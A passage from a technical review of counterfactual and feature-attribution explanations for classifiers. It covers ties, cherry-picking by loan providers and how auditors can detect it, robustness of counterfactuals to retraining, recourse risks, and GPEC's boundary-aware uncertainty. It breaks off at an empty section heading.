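Trying every possible change is impossible, so EVA calculates guaranteed upper limits on both overlaps.

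Fel and colleagues claim that, "under reasonable assumptions", EVA ranks features in the best order for one measure of how easily the top-ranked features can flip the label. In their proof, they assume that the smallest change is unique and set ε to its length. They call the features that this change alters "essential" and show that each has a positive score. If freezing an essential feature did not lower the overlap, some other change of the same size or smaller would flip the label without altering that feature, which would contradict uniqueness. The remaining features score zero because freezing them leaves the smallest change available.

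The first part of the argument fails at a tie. For the loan rule, let the lead of "approve" over "refuse" be the larger of x₁ and x₂, minus 1. At (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.5, the overlap is zero. If we freeze x₁, x₂ can still reach 1, so the overlap stays at zero and EVA gives x₁ a score of zero. x₂ also scores zero, for the same reason. Each feature can flip the decision by itself, but both would look unimportant from their scores. Freezing both features together lowers the overlap by 0.5, so EVA can detect their importance as a group, but only if someone tests that group.

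Exact ties are rare enough on continuous data for the assumption to hold almost everywhere, but near-ties are still a problem. At (0.51, 0.5) with ε = 0.49, EVA correctly ranks x₁ above x₂, but gives it a score of only 0.01. The proof uses exact overlaps, whereas in practice EVA uses upper limits on them, and an error of just over 0.01 in one limit could reverse the ranking. FAME, the 2026 method described earlier, also relies on cautious bounds, but uses them to find which features must stay fixed to preserve the label. At (0.5, 0.5), it would keep both features in the explanation, because freeing either one allows the label to flip.

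### Different distances, constraints and solvers

In practice, one input more often has several answers because people set up the search differently. For the applicant at (0.51, 0.5), the smallest change is to raise x₁ if a unit of each feature counts the same, but to raise x₂ if a unit of x₁ counts 3% more than a unit of x₂. Few banks could justify their weights to within 3%. Constraints can also change the answer, for example if the bank assumes that applicants cannot change their income. So can the solver, since a search that stops at the first change it finds that flips the label might return either one.

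When a classifier has more than two labels, the smallest change also depends on which label is the target. Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that a person might be content with any of several outcomes. A handwritten digit has nine other labels, so it has at least nine possible counterfactuals, even with one distance measure. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on every possible target class in two image datasets, and described the target class as a critical but underexplored factor.

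In *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) measured how much these choices matter by comparing over 192,000 explanations from 12 methods run on 40 datasets. In the version published in 2024, they call the disagreement "alarmingly high" and attribute it mainly to the dataset and the type of algorithm. A dishonest provider with several explanations to choose from could often pick one that includes a feature it wants to mention or leaves out one it wants to hide.

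*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. For this applicant, every feature appeared in the explanation from at least one algorithm. A bank could therefore blame the refusal on any feature, and each explanation would still describe a change that led to approval.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that even a single counterfactual method can produce a very large number of answers when there are many features, and uses a German credit dataset with 20 features. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, where a developer looking for faults in a model benefits from seeing many answers, from adversarial ones, where an applicant who suspects discrimination sees only the answer that the bank chose to send.

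### Choosing the convenient answer

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when a provider's choice of explanation is dishonest. The provider starts with a set of models and explanation methods, and a rule for ranking explanations. Together, the models and methods produce a set of possible explanations for each input. An explanation is cherry-picked if the provider reports it even though another one in that set ranks higher.

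The ranking needs a tie-breaking rule, such as reporting the explanation found first. Any other tied explanation then counts as cherry-picked under the definition, even though it is just as good. This is a bit harsh on a provider who reports x₂ instead of x₁ to the applicant at (0.5, 0.5), but it prevents the provider from choosing case by case. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the ranking rule is too coarse.

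In one of their invented examples, a bank refuses a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the five changes that would get her the loan are:

| Change | Features changed | Scaled Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, and male instead of female | 2 | 1.044 |
| €1,000 more income, a permanent job, and one year older | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank prefers to change as few features as possible, it should report the first change, which reveals that the model uses gender. But the bank can look at all five changes, decide to report the second, and then claim that it ranks explanations by distance, a rule under which the second change is the best. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the bank leaves out the rule it originally used. An auditor can't identify omittance from this case, since both rules are reasonable.

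They then tested whether an auditor could catch such a bank on real data. They trained a random forest to predict income from census records and used DiCE, the sampling method described earlier, to produce ten candidate explanations per person. The imaginary provider avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Even with the full code and random seeds, the auditor's success depended on the ranking rule that the provider claimed to use:

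- If the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor found better candidates than the reported ones within the first ten people.
- If the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the first ten people revealed nothing. Among the first 100, eight reported explanations were worse than they should have been.

Ties explain much of this difference. The number of changed features is a small whole number, so many candidates tie, and the provider can pick one that leaves sex unchanged without breaking its own rule. A larger audit would help. If the eight suspicious cases were scattered at random among the 100, an audit of ten people would miss all eight about 42% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for an audit of 50.

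Without the seeds, cherry-picked explanations are much harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs that differed only in whether DiCE was allowed to change the sensitive features. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features than the unrestricted one, on average across 500 people. DiCE stops at the first change that flips the label, so limiting its options can prevent pointless changes. An auditor who expected cherry-picked explanations to look worse would therefore often be wrong.

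An auditor who sees only the explanations can prove very little. Hinns and colleagues show that if the provider could have used any model and any method, any explanation could be the best one. They note an exception for simple models. Suppose a provider claims to use a linear model but tells one refused applicant to earn more and another to earn less. That claim must be false, because a linear model gives income the same sign for every applicant.

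These experiments used one dataset and mostly one method, which was not designed to find the smallest change. The exact solvers described earlier would leave a provider less freedom, because once the bank has declared its distance and constraints, an auditor can run a solver to check whether the reported change is the smallest. The bank would still choose the distance, the constraints and the rule for ties. Hinns and colleagues want regulators and industries to agree on such choices in advance, and recommend fixing the random seeds by policy. They acknowledge that an auditor who reproduces a declared run cannot tell what else the provider tried.

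A bank can have a good and honest reason to leave gender out of an explanation. If the explanation is meant to tell an applicant what to do next, she can't use the fact that being male would have changed the decision. But that is the fact she most needs if the explanation is meant to help her contest the decision, so no single ranking rule serves both purposes well.

### Asking for a stronger guarantee

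Amgoud and Cooper (2026) show in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that some inputs have no explanation at all if we try to avoid these choices by asking for counterfactuals that rely on one of the stronger guarantees instead of a distance.

They list nine desirable properties and prove which combinations are possible when every feature has a finite number of values. In their example, a classifier decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

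| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

On a hot day, the temperature is a strong explanation for choosing the beach, because any other temperature would change the destination. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, there is no strong explanation for choosing the cinema. Changing the activity might not change the decision, since a friend who likes climbing would also end up at the cinema. The decision also stays the same if the temperature changes to mild, or if the temperature changes to mild and the activity to skiing.

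One of their impossibility results generalises this example. No method can always give an answer while naming only values that the input already has and guaranteeing that the label changes no matter which new values replace them.

In total, Amgoud and Cooper identify five types of counterfactual. They divide them into necessary reasons, which name present values whose removal changes the label, and sufficient reasons, which name values whose presence changes it:

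| Type | What it guarantees | Does it always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Every input without these values has a different label | No |
| Local necessary | Replacing exactly these values of this input always changes its label | No |
| Global sufficient | Every input with these values has a different label | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values that this input lacks | No |
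| Credulous sufficient | Giving this input these new values, and keeping the rest, changes its label | Yes |

A global sufficient reason always exists because any complete input with a different label counts as one. Credulous sufficient reasons have the weakest guarantee, and Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method based on the smallest distance produces reasons of this type. The smallest change therefore always exists in their setting, but it is only certain to work if everything else stays the same. Even a credulous reason may not exist if the explanation can use only features that the person can change.

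An input can have several smallest changes even when each change must be guaranteed to flip the label. For example, on a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, changing only the temperature always changes the destination, and so does changing only the activity. Both are local necessary reasons of the same length.

Ties are easy to overlook, even in a small example. For the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the paper lists only a switch to hot weather as a change that alters the fewest features. But according to its table of outcomes, a switch to skiing also changes the decision while altering just one feature.

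Checking that a change is the smallest is much harder in larger problems. Amgoud and Cooper consider classifiers written as logical formulas with yes-or-no features. Checking that a proposed change flips the label takes time proportional to the number of features, but checking that no smaller change exists is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

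## What happens to the explanation where the classes overlap?

For a fixed classifier, exact ties for the smallest change are rare. But a learning procedure fits the classifier to past cases, and where the classes overlap, a slightly different set of cases can move the decision boundary a long way. The smallest change then depends on which cases the bank happened to collect.

### How far an error moves the boundary

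Let η(x) be the class probability of class 1 for an input x. The classifier that makes the fewest errors chooses class 1 wherever η(x) is above 0.5, so its boundary is at the point x* where η(x*) = 0.5. A trained classifier has only an estimate of η. Suppose that near x* this estimate is too low by e. It reaches 0.5 where the true probability is 0.5 + e, so the trained boundary is at a point x̂ with η(x̂) = 0.5 + e. Between x* and x̂, η rises by roughly its slope times the distance, which gives

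x̂ − x* ≈ e / η′(x*)

An error in the estimated probability shifts the classifier's boundary by that error divided by the slope of the true probability. With several features, the slope is measured in the steepest direction, and the boundary moves perpendicular to itself.

Take one feature and two equally common classes, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Class 1 has its mean at μ and class 2 at −μ. The logarithms of the two densities differ by −(x − μ)²/2 + (x + μ)²/2 = 2μx, so η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2μx)). This equals 0.5 at x = 0, where its slope is μ/2. An error of 0.05 therefore moves the boundary by about 0.1/μ:

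| | μ = 2 | μ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible error rate | 2.3% | 40% |
| Slope of the class probability at the boundary | 1 | 0.125 |
| Shift caused by an error of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

If a bank estimates the repayment rate near the boundary from 100 similar applicants, the standard error is 0.05, so its estimate could easily be off by that much.

The best boundary, at 0, puts an input at 0.1 in class 1, and the smallest change that flips its label is a fall of 0.1. When μ = 2, the error moves the boundary to 0.05 or −0.05, so the smallest change becomes a fall of 0.05 or 0.15. When μ = 0.25, an estimate that is too low moves the boundary to 0.4. This puts the input in class 2, and the smallest change becomes a rise of 0.3. An estimate that is too high moves the boundary to −0.4, and the smallest change becomes a fall of 0.5. The direction can reverse because, when μ = 0.25, the true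 probability of class 1 at 0.1 is only 51%, so neither label is much better than the other.

This is hard to detect from the classifier's accuracy. With μ = 0.25, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.4 raises the error rate from 40.1% to 40.9%, a difference that a test on 1,000 cases could easily miss. Yet the two classifiers give different labels to 15% of inputs. Such disagreement between classifiers of similar accuracy is called predictive multiplicity, and it is hard to avoid when the classes overlap heavily.

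Using the same error of 0.05 for overlapping and separated classes exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The overlapping classes here have about seven times as many cases near the boundary, so a learner that estimates the probability by counting nearby cases would make a smaller error for them. Their boundary would then move about three times as far as it does for the separated classes, rather than eight times. Forests and neural networks don't assume that the two classes are equally common normal distributions of equal width. A learner that correctly assumed this could do much better by placing the boundary halfway between the class averages. With 10,000 cases, the boundary would typically be off by 0.01, however much the classes overlapped.

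### The offset blob

Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues built a dataset to see how EMAP behaves in a mixed region. Most of its points come from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. These points belong to class 2 if x₁ + x₂ is at least zero and to class 1 otherwise, so the boundary is a diagonal line. They then added a smaller cluster, the "offset blob", centred at (0.5, 0.5) on the class 2 side of the line, and assigned all its points to class 1.

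A random forest trained on these data achieved an F-score of 0.910. The F-score combines the share of points given a label that belong to that class with the share of points in that class that receive the label. The surrogate agreed with the forest on 93.5% of test points, and EMAP's perturbations succeeded 92.1% of the time. Both figures were about 98% on the easier half-moons data. The mean cosine similarity between LIME's weights and EMAP's reversed perturbations was 0.688 over 1,100 points, compared with 0.936 on half-moons.

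Chapman-Rounds and colleagues interpret the disagreement in EMAP's favour. LIME gave the class 1 points in the blob the same direction as the class 1 points on the other side of the diagonal. This captured the general trend but gave no sign that anything was unusual, so they call LIME's output "correct but misleading". EMAP's perturbations in the blob were "partly incorrect", but they were also so short that the researchers had to rescale the arrows to make them visible. They call this output "incorrect but indicative of low confidence". They explain the incorrect directions by noting that the region contains both classes, so there is "no single 'true' solution" for either EMAP or the forest to find.

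How mixed the region is depends on two details that the paper leaves open. It gives the blob's spread as 0.25 without saying whether this is a standard deviation or a variance, and the blob's size as 20% without saying of what. Suppose it is 20% of all points. At (0.5, 0.5), the main distribution has a density of 0.124, all of it class 2. The blob's density there is 2.55 if 0.25 is a standard deviation, so the probability of class 1 is

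0.2 × 2.55 / (0.2 × 2.55 + 0.8 × 0.124) = 84%

If 0.25 is a variance, the blob's density is 0.637 and the probability is 56%. (Taking 20% to mean a fifth as many points as the main cluster lowers these to 80% and 51%.)

The forest's F-score of 0.910 helps to decide whether 0.25 is a standard deviation or a variance. Even the best possible classifier mislabels some points in the mixed region, which limits its expected F-score. For class 1, the limit is about 0.92 if 0.25 is a standard deviation and about 0.85 if it is a variance. A forest could hardly reach 0.910 on new points if the limit were 0.85, so 0.25 is probably a standard deviation and 84% the right figure. The classes do overlap, but class 1 is clearly the better label at the blob's centre.

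### Is there a true answer in a mixed region?

With a standard deviation of 0.25, the best possible boundary can be calculated exactly. It consists of the diagonal line and a circle of radius 0.47 around (0.53, 0.53), inside which class 1 is the more likely label. From the blob's centre, the shortest way out of the circle is towards the diagonal, lowering both features by 0.30, a distance of 0.42. No other change that small flips the label. Within the circle, only its own centre has more than one smallest change, so the solution is unique almost everywhere in the region, even though the labels are mixed.

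The forest also has a definite boundary, even where the labels in its training data are mixed. EMAP is meant to explain the forest, so that boundary determines whether its perturbation is right. The surrogate is a more likely cause of any error than the mixed labels, because it disagreed with the forest on 6.5% of test points. The circle contains about 23% of all points, so if every disagreement fell inside it, the surrogate would have been wrong about the forest for more than a quarter of the points there. A search on the forest itself could have shown which of EMAP's arrows were wrong, but the paper reports no such check.

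The low similarity with LIME doesn't show that either method failed. At the blob's centre, LIME gives the general trend that raising both features leads to class 2. Raising each feature by 0.37 does leave the circle, but the shorter way out is in the opposite direction. Inside the circle, the shortest ways out point in all directions, so their cosine similarity with a fixed direction would average about zero. If it averaged zero for the 23% of points inside and 0.936 for the rest, the overall mean would be 0.72, close to the reported 0.688.

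The very short arrows are harder to explain by overlap alone. The blob's centre is 0.42 from the diagonal, which is closer than the main cluster's average of 0.80 but still not very close. The forest had probably cut the region into small pockets around individual training points, or the surrogate had placed its boundary badly. In either case the short arrows reflect the trained models, and a forest trained on a fresh sample would have its pockets in other places.

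A learner cannot reliably find the boundary in a mixed region. If the variance had been 0.25, the probability of class 1 would have peaked at 58%, and an estimate 9 points too low throughout would have erased the circular part of the boundary. The blob's centre would then have switched to class 2, and the smallest change that flips its label would have jumped from 0.24 to 0.71. The shift formula cannot predict this jump because it assumes that the boundary moves only a little, whereas here part of it disappears.

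### Retraining the model

Classifiers in use change when they are retrained on new data or from a different random starting point. The smallest change that flips a label may then stop working, because it only just reaches the boundary. If retraining is equally likely to move the boundary towards the applicant or away from her, the change fails about half the time, whether the boundary moves by 0.05 or by 0.4. The overlap determines how much further she would have had to go for the change to still work after retraining.

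Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) tested how well counterfactuals computed for one model work on others with similar error rates, in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. Using two credit datasets, they computed counterfactuals for a linear model or random forest and tried them on other models of both types. Two methods looked for small changes, and a third looked for applicants who resembled real ones in the data. The third method's counterfactuals required larger changes but worked better on other models in almost every test, with an exception when they moved from a forest to linear models on one dataset.

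One of the paper's examples suggests why small changes carry over badly to other equally accurate models. An applicant had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four payments over 90 days late. The change from one small-change method lowered the number of payments 30 to 59 days late to two, but raised the number 60 to 89 days late from zero to two. The change from the other gave her −0.13 property loans. The method that stayed close to real applicants set every kind of late payment to zero. One model may happen to score an applicant higher for two more late payments, but there is no reason to expect the same from an equally accurate model.

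In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) made the differences between models as small as they could. For each of six datasets, they trained 100 new neural networks that differed only in their random starting point, and 100 more that were each trained with a single case left out. For four of the datasets, the table gives the share of smallest Euclidean changes that no longer worked, along with the results of their proposed correction, Stable Neighbor Search.

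| Dataset | Failed: one case left out | Failed: new random start | Failed after correction (case left out, new start) | Average length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% | 56% | 0%, 6% | 4.49 → 6.23 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 55% | 61% | 0%, 0% | 0.11 → 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 72% | 0%, 4% | 2.65 → 4.68 |
| Seizure | 64% | 77% | 2%, 13% | 8.23 → 9.60 |

With another search method, 94% of the changes on the seizure data failed. Random movement of the boundary in either direction cannot explain failure rates this far above half. They probably arise because the search picks a place where one network's boundary is unusually close to the input, and another network's boundary is likely to be further away there. Some adversarial changes to images are similar, because they exploit a weakness specific to one network and barely affect retrained copies, although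 many others also work on the copies.

Moving further past the boundary doesn't reliably help in a neural network. Black and colleagues found that the length of a change explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in how often it failed. A longer step is safer with a linear classifier because it has only one boundary, but a deep network can have several, and a step away from one may lead towards another. Their correction starts from an existing counterfactual and searches nearby for an input that the network labels confidently and whose score is not very sensitive to small changes. It does this by maximising the average score along a straight line from the all-zero input to the candidate. Their supporting theorem covers only retraining of the network's last layer, but the correction also worked well in these broader tests. On HELOC, though, it made the average change more than 15 times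 as long.

Later work confirms the problem and shows that a method that protects counterfactuals against one kind of retraining may not protect them against another. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared eight kinds of change to a network, with 1,000 changed networks for each of four datasets. Bootstrap retraining, which draws a new sample from the same training data, altered only 4.9% of predictions on test inputs, and small random adjustments to the network's parameters altered 0.95%. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search remained valid after only 52% to 68% of all the changes, depending on the dataset. They are more vulnerable than ordinary inputs because they are concentrated near the boundary, where a small shift can change their label.

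As expected, more counterfactuals survived where the classes overlapped less, though four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. The classifiers for the breast-cancer data were about 97% accurate, so there was little overlap, and 68% of the counterfactuals survived. For the other three datasets, accuracy was 72% to 74% and survival was 52% to 60%. Nearly a third of the counterfactuals failed even on the breast-cancer data, where the classes were easy to separate, as one would expect of changes that stop at the boundary.

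Kostrzewa and Zięba also tested methods designed to produce counterfactuals that survive retraining. One, APΔS, has a statistical guarantee against small parameter adjustments. On the breast-cancer data, its counterfactuals survived 94% of those adjustments but only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. RobX moves each counterfactual towards a stable training example, and its counterfactuals survived at least 99.4% of every kind of model change on every dataset. On HELOC, however, its changes to the input were more than twice as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' search.

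But stability does not always require larger changes. On the three datasets other than breast cancer, 84% to 96% of the changes APΔS returned survived, and they were smaller than those returned by Wachter and colleagues' search. Size here means the scaled change averaged over all features. Wachter and colleagues' search had evidently not found the smallest change by that measure, so some of the fragility of its results was avoidable.

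### Satisfying all the models at once

If several models are about equally good, an applicant could ask for a change that satisfies all of them. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measures how demanding this requirement is. One test uses 24 linear models of similar accuracy on German Credit and considers applicants whom at least half the models reject. Each applicant can change their features by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, with each feature measured in standard deviations.

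- For a single model, averaged over the 24, 92.5% of applicants could get approval within this limit.
- If each applicant had to be able to satisfy every model, but could make a different change for each, the figure was 64.4%.
- If one change had to satisfy all 24 models, it was 57.2%.

Most of the fall occurs even without requiring a common change, mostly because at least one model requires a larger change than these applicants can make. Conflicting directions account for only another 7 points. With a limit of 5 units, Jabbari's method found a common change for 99.7% of them. This sort of overlap therefore makes the recommended changes larger, but good advice is still possible for most people.

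A change that satisfies every model on a list can still fail if the bank adopts a model that is not on the list. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Jabbari looked for the smallest change, up to a limit of 3 units, that would satisfy 12 neural networks, and found one for 92% of people. When he tested these changes on 50 new networks of the same design, none satisfied all 50. The smallest change barely passes the strictest of the 12 networks, so it fails on a slightly stricter one. When he instead used the full 3 units to raise the lowest score among the 12, 90% of the changes satisfied all 50 new networks. On the German Credit dataset, only 20% did.

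A less demanding goal is to find a change that most retrained models would accept. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a set of admissible models, which differ in their data sample, random seed or training settings. It estimates the chance that a model drawn at random from this set would accept a proposed input, and requires this chance to reach a chosen level. The level has to be chosen with care, because models can agree on an input even when its class probability isn't high. With enough data, every retrained model might approve an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 51%.

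### Advice that leads to the boundary

An applicant can therefore follow the advice, get the loan from any version of the classifier, and still be about as likely to default as to repay. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) proves that when applicants follow such advice, the classifier becomes less accurate overall. Suppose the best possible classifier refuses an applicant who has a 10% chance of repaying. The refusal has a 10% chance of being wrong. If she moves to the boundary and her chance of repaying actually rises to 50%, the bank approves her, and the approval has a 50% chance of being wrong.

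If the two classes are normal and equally common, and everyone the bank refuses moves to the boundary, the error rate changes from R to 1/4 + R/2. The people refused make up half the population, and the bank is now wrong about half of them, which contributes 25 percentage points of error. The approved half stay where they are and contribute R/2. In Fokkema and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the error rate rises from 12% (which they round to 0.1) to 31%.

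Under the same formula, the error rate for the two cases at the start of this section rises from 2.3% to 26% when the classes are well separated (μ = 2), but only from 40% to 45% when they overlap (μ = 0.25). Advice to stop at the boundary therefore reduces accuracy most where the classifier used to be reliable, because the error rate for overlapping classes was already high.

These figures assume what Fokkema and colleagues call the compliant case, in which changing the features also improves a person's chances. In the defiant case, changing the features leaves the chances the same, as when someone takes cough drops before a classifier checks their symptoms for Covid. The error rate in the two-dimensional example then rises to 50%.

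It is less clear whether a higher error rate means that the advice was harmful. The error rate counts a correct refusal and a repaid loan as equal successes. In the compliant case with μ = 2, 2.3% of the refused applicants would have repaid a loan before following the advice, compared with 50% afterwards. Many more people receive loans that they can repay, and many more default. A bank that loses as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan would be indifferent to lending at the boundary, but a default could ruin the borrower. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that borrowers and lenders may value the outcomes differently and leave that case for future work.

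Their experiments mostly support the theory. On a version of the half-moons data, the error rate rose for all ten types of classifier they tried, in one case from 3% to 26%. But on data shaped like two nested circles, recourse reduced logistic regression's error rate from 52% to 36%, because the straight boundary ran through the middle of both circles and moving people to it often put them inside the right class. On census data, Wachter and colleagues' search reduced the error rate of one tree ensemble from 15% to 5%, but raised that of most other classifiers. Nobody knows how real people's chances would have changed, so the census results depend on the accuracy of a separate model that the researchers trained to estimate them. The theorem applies only if the classifier is reasonably accurate about the people it refuses.

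A bank that expects applicants to follow its advice could move the boundary in advance. If everyone within a distance D of the boundary will make the change, the bank can raise its requirement by D and still lend to the same people as before. If the changes make those people more likely to repay, there are fewer defaults. If not, the bank's error rate stays the same and the changes have only created work. Either way, some applicants who would have got a loan immediately must now change something first.

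Another remedy is to advise people to go past the boundary until their chance of belonging to the better class is high. For the two normal classes, a class probability of 90% requires an x of about 1.1/μ. With μ = 2, this is 0.55, which most members of class 1 exceed. With μ = 0.25, it is 4.4, which only about one person in 100,000 exceeds. Where the overlap is this heavy, no realistic change in the recorded features could give an applicant a 90% chance of repaying, so any advice she could follow would be unreliable.

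## How can an explanation show that it is uncertain?

A bank that tells a refused applicant the smallest change that would get her the loan could also tell her how much to trust that explanation. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues argue that the length of FIMAP's perturbation automatically provides this information. A perturbation that is short for the dataset means the input is close to the decision boundary. They suggest examining such inputs by hand or with a slower explanation method.

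According to the FIMAP paper's abstract, the method gives an "implicit confidence estimate in its own explanations", but the results section uses the length of the perturbation as a proxy for confidence in the classifier's prediction. These are different things, because either the explanation or the prediction can be uncertain when the other is not.

### What the length measures

The bank's first classifier has a straight boundary, so the smallest Euclidean change has the same direction for every refused applicant, with £3 more income for every £4 less debt. An applicant almost at the threshold needs only a very small change, but its direction is certain.

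The opposite happens inside a circular boundary. The smallest change is longest at the centre, where its direction is arbitrary. Suppose the radius is 1 and we move an input sideways by 0.01. The direction of its smallest change turns by about 0.6 degrees if the input is 0.1 from the boundary, and by about 11 degrees if it is 0.95 from the boundary. The longest changes are therefore the least stable, and a user who worried only about short ones would miss them.

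The length of the smallest change is a better guide to whether retraining would flip the label and so reverse the direction of the change, but we have to compare it with how far retraining moves the boundary. In the earlier example with two normal classes, a typical error moved the boundary by 0.05 when the classes were well separated and by 0.4 when they overlapped. For an input 0.1 from the best boundary, the smallest change has length 0.1 in both cases. But if these errors follow a normal distribution, the input ends up on the wrong side 2.3% of the time when the classes are well separated and 40% of the time when they overlap.

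A small change does not always mean that the classifier lacks confidence. In a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the log-odds of the label equal the input's distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. At a distance of 0.1, the classifier gives its label a probability of 52% if ‖w‖ is 1 and 99.3% if ‖w‖ is 50.

Image classifiers can be very steep in this sense. The linear image classifier from earlier has 150,528 weights, each 0.001 in size. If we treat its score as log-odds, a picture with a score of 10 has a probability of 99.995%, yet changing every colour value by a fifteenth of a level would bring it to the boundary.

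Comparing each perturbation's length with the average for the dataset helps if the classifier is equally steep everywhere. For a linear classifier, ranking inputs by length is the same as ranking them by confidence. Neural networks and forests can be steep in one region and flat in another, so the two rankings can differ. A relative cut-off also flags the same share of inputs however far apart the classes are. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues, for example, highlighted the shortest 10% of perturbations on the half-moons data and the shortest 20% on the offset blob.

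### Could the network be averaging?

FIMAP's perturbations might also be short because of how it is trained, though this is an inference, and neither version of the paper discusses it. The network g, which produces the perturbations, receives an input but not its label. Where the classes are mixed, the forest may give neighbouring inputs opposite labels, so g should move them in opposite directions. A smooth network cannot easily reverse direction over a tiny distance, so g may produce a short perturbation that is a compromise between the two.

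Suppose g has to give the same perturbation p to a group of inputs at the surrogate's boundary. A share q of them need to move right to flip their labels, and the rest need to move left. Let the surrogate's log-odds for the right-hand label rise by k per unit. For a move to the right, the average training loss is smallest where the surrogate's probability for that label is

s = q − λ/k

where λ is the penalty on length, as before. With k = 2 and λ = 0.1, p is 1.47 if all the inputs need to move right. If only 60% do, p falls to 0.10, and at an even split it is zero. Disagreement between neighbours would therefore shorten the output a great deal. A short perturbation produced in this way would be a useful warning, because it would show that the direction is in doubt.

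Some evidence supports this idea. Adding g made the directions more stable, and Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2019) report that it worked particularly well with a heavy penalty on length, as one would expect of averaging. But averaging leaves many labels unflipped, whereas EMAP's success rate on the offset blob was 92.1%. The mixed circle holds about 23% of the points, so even if every failure occurred there, about two-thirds of the perturbations inside it worked.

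The surrogate could also cause short perturbations without any averaging. Its label differed from the forest's on 6.5% of the offset-blob test points. On those points, the surrogate already gives the label that g has to reach, so g needs to change little or nothing, and the result still counts as a success.

An exact search on the surrogate would help separate these causes. If g's output is shorter than the smallest change that flips the surrogate's label, a nearby boundary cannot explain why the output is so short. Neither paper reports this comparison.

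### How complicated is the boundary?

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, measure the shape of the boundary instead of the distance to it. In their example, two patients have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. The patients' explanations will be alike if the nearby boundary is smooth, but if it is jagged, cholesterol may be the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other.

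The GPEC method was designed for feature attributions, and the conference version of its paper appeared in 2024. It first collects points on the decision boundary. For a neural network, it takes pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, such as a picture and an adversarial version of it, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches the boundary.

GPEC then estimates the distance along the boundary between each pair of boundary points by linking the sampled points into a network and finding the shortest route between them. This equals the straight-line distance if the boundary is straight, but is longer if the boundary is wavy. GPEC converts a distance d into a similarity of exp(−λd), where λ (not FIMAP's penalty) controls how quickly similarity fades. With λ = 1, two points 1 unit apart have a similarity of 0.37 if the boundary between them is straight, but only 0.05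 if the route along the boundary is 3 units long.

Most inputs are not on the boundary, so GPEC gives each input x a weight for every sampled boundary point mᵢ. The weight wᵢ(x) is proportional to exp(−ρ‖x − mᵢ‖²), which favours nearby points, and the weights add up to 1. The similarity of two inputs, called the kernel, is the weighted average over all pairs of boundary points:

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ(x) wⱼ(x′) exp(−λdᵢⱼ)

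The last step uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from its values at known inputs and gives a variance for each prediction. The unknown function here is the weight that an explanation method gives to one feature. For a new input x*, the variance is

V(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

K contains the similarities between the inputs that already have explanations, and k* contains their similarities to x*. I is the identity matrix, and σ², which can differ from one input to another, is the noise in the known explanations.

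The formula is easier to follow when only one explanation is known. If we scale the kernel so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, the variance is V = 1 − c²/(1 + σ²), where c is the similarity between the two inputs and σ² is the noise variance. With no noise, the variance is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.91 for a similarity of 0.3. With a noise variance of 0.5, the variance for a similarity of 0.9 rises to 0.46.

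GPEC combines two sources of uncertainty. A complicated boundary lowers the similarity between inputs, so known explanations are less informative about new ones. An explanation method that relies on random samples also adds noise. GPEC estimates this noise by running the method repeatedly or takes it from the method's own intervals. When Hill and colleagues cut the number of samples from 200 to 5, the combined uncertainty rose at most of the plotted test points and fell at none.

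A theorem in the paper states that bending a boundary made of flat pieces lowers the similarity between inputs. The abstract incorrectly states that similarity increases as the boundary becomes more complex. The proof covers only small values of ρ, for which distant parts of the boundary still affect the similarity.

GPEC's variance formula uses the noise in the known explanations but not their values. With fixed settings, it gives the same variance whether neighbouring explanations agree or contradict one another. GPEC therefore assumes, without checking, that explanations vary more where the boundary is complicated.

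This assumption can fail on the circle. Hill and colleagues mostly used λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1. With these settings, the inputs (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) give almost equal weight to every point of a circle of radius 1, so GPEC rates them as nearly identical. It would therefore treat the explanation at either input as an excellent guide to the explanation at the other, even though the score's gradient points to the right at one and to the left at the other.

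### Testing GPEC

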